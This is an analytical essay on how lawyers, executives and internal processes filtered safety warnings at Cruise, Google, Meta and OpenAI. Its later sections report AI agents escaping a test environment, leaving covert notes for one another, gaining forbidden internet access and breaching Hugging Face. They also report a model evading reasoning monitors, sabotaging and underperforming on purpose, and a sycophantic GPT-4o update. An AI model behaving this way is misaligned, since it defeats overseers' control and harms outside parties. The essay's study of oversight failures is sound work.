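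Cruise had reasons to want a favourable report. Bleich had proposed hiring an outside firm because he thought nobody would trust the word of Cruise's employees. Cruise paid for the investigation (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). Koopman advises readers to assume that both the report and Exponent's annex present Cruise as favourably as possible. But the report reproduces many of the messages that make Cruise look worst. Outsiders can read them because Cruise waived attorney-client privilege over the report and over its in-house lawyers' communications about the crash.

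Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. But it also calculated that the car would have just avoided her if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman points out that the car had sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it. He also complains that Exponent judges the car sometimes as a superior robot and sometimes as an ordinary driver.

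### What the crash cost Cruise

On 3 October Cruise's safety engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West understood the warning but refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. Cruise then halted driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 cars.

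The fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million, well below the $8 million to $12 million that Koopman says the injured woman will reportedly receive. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024), and CarPro reports that the agency also required a plan to improve Cruise's compliance with crash-reporting rules. In the criminal case, Cruise was fined $500,000, and prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement within three years. The state utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

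Losing regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more. Vogt resigned, other leaders involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

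## How legal review changed research findings at Google and Meta

Companies rarely waive attorney-client privilege as Cruise did, so it is usually hard to tell how lawyers have affected a warning about risk. Google and Meta are partial exceptions, because reporters learned of emails about edits to Google's research papers, and Meta gave four internal documents to the District of Columbia's attorney general before trying to take them back.

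### What privilege protects

A company that claims attorney-client privilege over a message must prove that it applies. In a 1981 case about the drug maker Upjohn, the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover ordinary employees who give the company's lawyers information needed for legal advice.

The privilege covers what people told the lawyer, not the underlying facts. In the invented launch described earlier, an engineer might write to a lawyer to ask whether the company must report that an agent used a forbidden password in 6 of 200 runs. The company could probably withhold that message, but opponents in a lawsuit could still question the engineer under oath about how many runs failed. Copying a lawyer on an email about the launch date would not protect it, because nobody was asking for legal advice.

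Companies send risky research through lawyers partly so the lawyers can advise on the findings, and partly in the hope of keeping the research out of court. A report a lawyer commissioned to give legal advice is more likely to stay confidential than one an engineer wrote for the launch team. But the company can lose that protection by sharing the report with outsiders, and a judge may deny it if staff used the report for ordinary business. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep a report from the people who could fix the problem it describes.

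The case for privilege is that people speak more freely when their words can't be used against them. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* went against Meta in October 2025, but it describes this benefit warmly. It says clients can make ill-advised suggestions in private, and a good lawyer will tell them, in words attributed to Elihu Root, "that they are damned fools and should stop". An engineer alarmed by a test result might well confide in a lawyer before writing to a vice president. If the company's opponents could read that conversation, a cautious company might tell its engineers not to have it.

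Privilege does not protect a client who uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, an opponent invoking this exception must show probable cause, which is much less than proof, to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for that purpose and misused the advice. Courts there also apply the exception to other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent" with a fair contest between two sides. The dispute over Meta's documents was largely about what misconduct that phrase covers.

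### What privilege does to breach investigations

The best evidence on how legal privilege affects written warnings comes from cybersecurity. A company that discovers hackers in its network often calls a specialist lawyer early on, and the lawyer hires the investigators who work out what went wrong. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews about how this arrangement works. The interviews were with security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers, according to Baker (2022) in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*.

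They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, and sometimes to write no report at all. Lawyers also limited who inside the company could see the findings. A recommendation is awkward in court because it implies that the company could have done the same thing before the breach. But security teams need the recommendations most, because a list of what the hackers did doesn't include ways to keep the next ones out.

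Lawyers had learned this caution from court decisions. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over its investigators' report, which it had shared with about 50 employees and several regulators. The judge also thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The ruling gave lawyers at other banks an obvious reason to show such reports to fewer people.

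Interviews are good evidence that a practice exists, particularly when people with opposing interests describe it, and breach lawyers had strong reasons to defend their conduct. Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure how often lawyers suppress reports, or whether companies with less detailed reports suffer more attacks. They conclude that lawyers in these cases "frequently undermine the long-term cybersecurity of their clients" (quoted in Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing*, 2022). This inference from the practices is plausible, but they did not observe the effect directly.

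Breach lawyers also arrive after the damage, when lawsuits are likely. Meta's lawyers had plaintiffs to consider too, but an AI developer testing an unreleased model usually doesn't, so its lawyers may feel less pressure to avoid putting things in writing.

### When "concerns" became "considerations"

In mid-2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks on research papers. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, 2020) describes how scientists had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on topics such as analysing faces or categorising people by race or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told one paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from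 the real challenges.

The best-documented edits were to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which Nicholas Carlini of Google and 11 co-authors, several of them from universities and other companies, released in December 2020. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-2 produce hundreds of thousands of passages, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data. Dozens contained the names or contact details of real people, so a stranger who knew how to look could get private information from a model.

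Reuters reported that the paper's review took more than 100 emails. After the review, the authors removed an explanation of how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. In a February 2021 email that Reuters obtained, Carlini told hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He said the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required the authors to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google's technology, and the finding that a model had leaked copyrighted text.

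Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said they had no problem with the subject but had found legal terms used inaccurately. That explanation fits some of the edits better than others. In European law, a "personal data breach" can require a company to notify the authorities within 72 hours, and "sensitive" data usually means particular kinds of data, such as health records. A lawyer has good reason to object when a scientist uses either term loosely.

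"Concerns" and "dangers" have no such legal meaning. Replacing them removes the scientists' view of how much their result matters, which lawyers are not qualified to correct. General Motors had similarly given its engineers a list of words to avoid. Deleting the copyright finding did more harm than any change of wording, because a careful reader can recognize "considerations" as a softened word but cannot recover a missing result.

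Co-authors who did not work for Google published the copyright finding anyway that same month, on a blog run by Berkeley's AI researchers. They described how GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, had reproduced about a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google's lawyers could not edit their post. An engineer running a confidential safety test inside one company has no outside co-authors who can publish the finding.

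Google promised to change its review process in February 2021. By then it had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, Gebru after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, told staff that teams were trying out a questionnaire to sort projects by risk and that most papers would need no extra vetting. These changes may well have made reviews quicker, but they did not settle who has the final say when a scientist and a lawyer disagree about a paper's wording.

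Carlini's paper later regained some of its tone. The abstract of the version presented at a security conference in August 2021 uses the word "Worryingly" to introduce the finding that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller ones. The December abstract had reported the same finding without that word.

### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

By October 2022 Meta was facing a large group of federal lawsuits in California over social media's effects on young people. The District of Columbia brought its own case a year later. Meta gave the District four documents of messages in which researchers told one another what the company's lawyers had advised. The messages dated from November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal lawsuits had begun. When the District pointed out that the documents might be privileged, Meta demanded them back.

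In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to let Meta withhold the documents as privileged. She held that the crime-fraud exception applied, writing that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability. She rejected a separate argument that Meta had waived privilege when a senior executive publicly denied that the company buried research it disliked.

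Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, examined the same documents and came to the opposite conclusion (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, January 2026).

| | Judge Williams, District of Columbia | Judge Kang, federal court |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents 1 and 2** | Lawyers advised removing passages which showed that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | Researchers discussed a possible change to a study proposal, but the wording "ultimately" stayed the same |
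| **Document 3** | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | Researchers discussed redesigning a study with lawyers, but not destroying or altering evidence |
| **Document 4** | Lawyers advised on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested several edits to the slides, and the slides changed |

The judges applied different law and asked different questions. Williams asked whether the advice was meant to obscure Meta's liability, while Kang asked whether anyone had destroyed evidence. Meta said it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that Kang ordered Meta to produce those versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. Kang added that his ruling would have no basis if the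 earlier versions did not exist. In May 2026 he handled another dispute over a slide deck the same way, ordering Meta to produce the original but letting it withhold an employee's messages with lawyers, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

If a company keeps every version of a slide, plaintiffs can compare them, but an executive at a presentation sees only the final version and has no reason to suspect that there was another. The fourth document therefore matters most for understanding how warnings are passed on inside a company, because its slides were meant for executives and Kang found no real dispute that they had changed. How much information the executives lost depends on which words the lawyers altered. A lawyer may have corrected a loose claim about what the law requires, or cut the only sentence that said how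 many teenagers were seeing harmful posts.

Neither judge found that Meta had committed fraud. Williams wrote in a footnote that she had found only probable cause, and that whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to engage in misconduct was not before her. Meta disagreed with her ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Kang's review supports that statement for the four documents, but it does not address the complaint about research that lawyers may have blocked before it produced findings.

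Williams declined to reconsider in January 2026. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) quotes her as saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. In July the District's Court of Appeals refused to intervene because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That is a much weaker finding than agreement with her decision.

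Business groups had urged the appeals court to overturn the ruling. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that Williams never identified a crime or fraud that Meta had hired its lawyers to further. The objection is serious because much of a lawyer's ordinary work is advising clients how to limit their liability. If doing so during a lawsuit counts as misconduct, engineers and lawyers may talk to each other less. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell", which suggests that such advice has become routine.

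### The virtual-reality researchers

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that people had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He alleged that Meta then ordered the researchers to delete the evidence.

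Meta called the accusations nonsense and said the researchers had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete information from children under 13 if a parent has not consented.

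No court has ruled on the German interview. The two researchers complained about what happened to the results, and the number of approved studies shows only how much research Meta started. Privacy law is a better answer to their complaint, at least for a recording. But a company can usually delete a recording and still write down, without names, that a child reported being propositioned.

Meta has also tried to use privilege to restrict what a former researcher may say in the federal litigation. A judge rejected one attempt in December 2025, according to *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses* (Eslinger, 2025). In August 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the combined lawsuits, ruled that Meta could not broadly invoke privilege to stop a former researcher from testifying about his allegation that its in-house lawyers had interfered with his work.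 She questioned whether that work was relevant to the case, as Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports.

### A settlement that leaves privilege in place

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing and said the deal built on its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers. Meta (2026) presented it as a model for TikTok and YouTube to follow. The District will receive between $90 million and $129 million to end its lawsuit, so a court is unlikely to decide in that case whether Meta misused its lawyers' advice.

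Most of the terms, such as a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, concern the product, and most of the obligations last ten years. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance by examining its data, systems and records and talking to its staff. But the auditor is not entitled to privileged material. If Meta's researchers do their most worrying work under the direction of lawyers, the auditor may never see it.

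A lot therefore depends on how carefully Meta decides what is privileged, and its opponents say it has claimed too much. In March 2026, school districts and attorneys general said they would seek sanctions because Meta had produced, months after the deadline for gathering evidence, more than 73,841 documents it had previously listed as privileged. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reported the figure, which comes from the plaintiffs. If it is right, Meta withheld tens of thousands of documents for no good legal reason during the part of the lawsuit when they would have been most useful. Gonzalez Rogers quickly approved the settlement, but she too raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

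Individuals and school districts can still sue, because the settlement does not cover their claims. In early September, lawyers for people who say social media injured them asked the court to appoint a special master, an independent official, to review Meta's privilege claims, Law360 reported.

### Two hundred pages that every department approved

Meta's rules for its chatbots were flawed even though lawyers, engineers and policy staff had all approved them. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed the rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved it.

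*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes one rule that made it acceptable for a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another rule allowed a chatbot to describe a child as attractive and gave "your youthful form is a work of art" as an example. Meta confirmed that the document containing these rules was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children and said they were inconsistent with its broader policies.

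The problems with these rules were clear without specialist knowledge, so they were not missed because one profession failed to explain them to another. Each department may have checked only the pages that concerned it and assumed that somebody else had read the rest. The lawyers may have looked for illegal content and the engineers for rules that contractors could apply consistently. Requiring several approvals can make this worse, since a reviewer who sees four other departments on the list has less reason to read the whole document carefully.

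The reviewers may also have read the passages and accepted them. A neighbouring rule forbade chatbots to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, so whoever wrote this part had thought about where to draw a line. The list of departments that approved the rules doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't record what their staff read or what they were checking for.

Unlike the edited slides and papers, the chatbot rules were written in plain words, with examples. A reporter who obtained the document could therefore see the problem at once, and Meta dropped the passages within weeks.

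## How safety evidence entered OpenAI's release decisions

At Meta, several departments approved the same bad rules. OpenAI had a different problem in 2022 and 2023, when its chief executive reportedly claimed that a safety board had given approvals when it had not. OpenAI has since published rules on who reviews a model, and two later releases give some idea of how well those rules work.

| Release | Evidence | Who had it | Who decided | What was lost |
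|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 2022–23 | Whether a safety board had approved a release, or needed to | The safety board and OpenAI's top lawyer | Sam Altman, though a colleague had GPT-4 Turbo reviewed anyway | The directors' knowledge of which approvals were missing |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers' dislike of how the model behaved | The testers | OpenAI has not named them | The reason for the testers' dislike |
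| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Tests of its hacking ability | OpenAI's evaluators and outside experts | OpenAI has not named them | Any disagreement inside the company |

### A legal opinion that the lawyer did not recognise

OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. Witnesses in court called it the deployment safety board. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and from the spring 2026 trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Altman.

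According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and did not tell the directors, according to *OpenAI #12*, a commentary that sides firmly against Altman. The test involved an early version of the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the Bing chatbot made threatening comments in 2023 and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. A review before the India test might have caught this behaviour, but no published evidence shows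 that it would have.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, was about whether OpenAI's legal department had decided that it did not need to go to the joint board. Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the department had. According to Windows Central, a screenshot that colleagues gathered as evidence against Altman shows him making this claim on Slack, and OpenAI's top lawyer denied it. Murati repeated her account under oath in a recorded deposition played at the trial. TechYes reported that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel at the time, and his account did not match Altman's. AI Directory adds that she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

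A technology chief can dispute the chief executive's opinion of how risky a model is, but has no standing to dispute a lawyer's opinion of what the rules require. If the chief executive says the legal department sees no need for a review, the discussion therefore ends unless somebody asks the lawyer. Murati did. She didn't need legal expertise to do so, but she did need the seniority to question Altman and call Kwon. An engineer three levels down might have taken Altman's word for it. A simple safeguard is for the lawyer to send the opinion, along with the question it answers, directly to the people who run the review.

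The evidence shows that the two accounts differ, but not why. Kwon might have told Altman something narrower, for example that no contract strictly required a review, and Altman might have restated it as permission to skip one. Murati evidently didn't believe this. She now runs a rival AI company, but according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so she doesn't seem to have been trying to remove him.

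Musk's lawyer went further than Murati, claiming that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. An expert on nonprofit governance told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming the lawyer's facts were true, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati, who was in a position to know, gave an account that contradicts those facts.

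### What the directors could not find out

Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (The Mendocino Voice). OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI can also point to a law firm's review of the directors' decision to fire Altman in November 2023, which they reversed within days. The review concluded that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", according to the published summary quoted in Fortune (2024).

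Former directors describe a loss of trust, which is compatible with the law firm's finding. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's account that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation", but that all four directors who fired him eventually stopped believing what he told them. A director could object to being misinformed about GPT-4 Turbo's review without thinking the model was dangerous. However, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the India test among the red flags that led to the firing, so safety was at least part of why the missing approvals mattered.

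Natasha McCauley, another director, testified that OpenAI's structure relied on its leaders to keep the board informed. The directors could fire the chief executive, but they learned about the safety reviewers' decisions largely from him.

OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, a month after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The framework created the Safety Advisory Group and gave it a monthly report from the staff who test models for severe risks. The group would send its recommendations to both Altman and the board, and the board could reverse the leadership's decision on a release, according to a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore. On paper, the directors no longer had to rely on Altman to learn what the reviewers thought. In May 2024 OpenAI added the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to an update on its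 voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

This procedure covers only the risks that OpenAI chooses to include. In April 2025 the company revised the framework and downgraded persuasion and manipulation. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought the change was reasonable, since such risks are hard to test before release and OpenAI could deal with misuse through its terms of service. Little more than a week after the revision, OpenAI released a model that manipulated users by flattering them, a form of manipulation that neither Etzioni nor the researcher had described.

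### Why good numbers outranked the testers

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. For that month's update, engineers built many versions and kept a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing how the users responded. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it the next day.

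HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

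OpenAI launched HH anyway, on 24 and 25 April. Users complained immediately. The model told one user, who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI gave a milder account of the warning in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. It wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some expert testers had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery on Slack but gave the decision-makers only a general impression. OpenAI may also have played down the warning, or employees may have remembered it as clearer than it was. If the decision-makers heard only "slightly off", they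 missed the most useful part of the finding, which was what the model was doing wrong.

The good A/B test score was also weak evidence about whether the training had gone wrong. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like flattery, so this probably helped teach the model to flatter. The test then measured whether users liked the result, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test.

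None of OpenAI's other launch tests measured sycophancy, so none could have settled the question. The company was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its launch process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The rules favoured a launch too. A failed safety test could block a release, but those tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly used those results to track progress. No rule specified what to do if the experts disliked a model that passed every test, so in practice someone would have had to justify withholding a popular update because of a feeling. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position before the Challenger launch, when he could only say that the cold was "away from goodness".

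OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the A/B test. By 2025 it was using the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly as an important measure of success. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that returning users show the product is useful. That is often true, but people who enjoy being flattered would probably return too.

Launching may still have been reasonable given what OpenAI's leaders knew. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the vibe check. But OpenAI has not published how often its testers dislike an update that turns out to be fine. If they object to half of such updates, their unease about HH was weak evidence. If they almost never do, OpenAI should have stopped the launch because of it. A company could measure this with little effort by recording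 what testers say about each update and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

### What OpenAI changed after the withdrawal

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The first promise matters most because testers can now cite it when they raise problems they can't quantify.

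Withdrawing HH didn't end the sycophancy, because the version OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoying. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases.

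In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model that outside psychiatrists found safer. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The new rule may well have survived, but OpenAI still faced the pressure that had made HH attractive.

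### How OpenAI reached the Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI had defined what would make a model Critical in cybersecurity, its highest rating, long before it built GPT-6 Astra. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

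After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The wording "may meet" followed on 18 August, and "meets" on 1 September.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, and on the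 operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

Even a threshold this specific required judgement. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described detailed results for only a few when it announced the rating, so somebody had to decide that these were enough. The experts' judgement carried more weight here than it had with GPT-4o, perhaps because they could show a working attack, which is much easier to defend in a meeting than a sense that the tone is wrong.

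### What OpenAI held back, and on what terms it released Astra

A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. These must cover both people who misuse the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. On 7 August, when OpenAI still only suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

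After its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had separately paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold when it announced the Critical rating on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

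OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to people doing defensive work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would have had to catch the remaining attempts, about one in 12. Monitors also watch Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI accepted that disruption to its main product, so its response went beyond changing a label.

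One of the safeguards, monitoring of Astra's reasoning, looked weaker by release day. OpenAI had listed it among its extra protections on 1 September, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could better control what its written reasoning showed, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught.

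OpenAI's answer was that Astra is less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, with production safeguards off for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But a model that can hide what it is doing is also harder to assess with behavioural tests, so the two findings should be read together. OpenAI stated the unfavourable finding in a separate, plain sentence that an executive skimming the page could find.

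### Did fixing the consequence in advance help?

The best evidence that safety findings influenced OpenAI's release decisions is how little proof the company needed before it acted on Astra. With GPT-4o, it had given good test results more weight than a vague warning. With Astra, "cannot rule out" was enough for it to pause work within a day, without anyone first proving that the model was dangerous. Under the same standard, Thiokol's engineers would have won their argument against launching Challenger.

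But Astra was an unusually easy test of the framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company only weeks earlier, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to that breach, not to the rating. Executives who had just dealt with the breach might have slowed down without a framework. A Critical rating is also evidence to customers that Astra is extraordinarily capable, so announcing it is not purely bad for OpenAI, whereas a finding that a chatbot is sycophantic has no such appeal. A better test would be a finding that delays OpenAI by months and makes its product look worse.

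OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had met it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Its announcements about Astra don't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether any of its members disagreed. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute showed that a rule can fail before anyone looks at the evidence if an executive says it doesn't apply. Publishing the threshold makes this harder, because outsiders can run their own tests and compare the results with the company's rating. On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities. Such tests could check the rating, but not whether the released model's safeguards were good enough.

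## Why early warnings did not reach OpenAI's leaders before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways about six weeks earlier. But when OpenAI restarted its tests four days before the break-in, the leaders in charge of responding to incidents did not know the most worrying part of what those staff had seen.

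### Who knew what, and when

Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August and the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, and many to work without internet access. In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another on internal software they shared. In an early note, an agent asked for a missing file. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board, and by 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet, partly by using information from the board.

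| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Agents in a hacking test were using the board and moving around the network | Advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared software | Opened a security incident and took the software offline |
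| 7 July | Leaders responsible for incident response | About the compromised software, but not about the board or why it mattered | Hacking tests resumed |
| 20 July | Responders, then executives | OpenAI's own agents were probably behind the break-in of 11 to 13 July | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

On-call staff had therefore identified the message board eight days before the next incident on the same software, but the leaders handling that incident did not know the board existed. OpenAI does not explain in either document what happened to the finding during those eight days. The observation from late May is even harder to trace, because OpenAI does not name the team that made it or say whether that team told anyone.

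No security incident was opened until the agents used the shared software so heavily that it stopped working on the night of 4 July. People have to deal with an outage, but they can leave a strange set of notes for later.

OpenAI's description of 27 June is also vague about who was in charge. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", but OpenAI does not say whom they advised or whether that person could have stopped the run despite the advice.

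Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their agents' activity, and they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Both companies could see that the same credentials had turned up in their investigations without understanding each other's systems.

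After that, information reached executives quickly. Teams across the company reported to them regularly, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2026) wrote when it first disclosed the incident.

### Why a security fix was not enough

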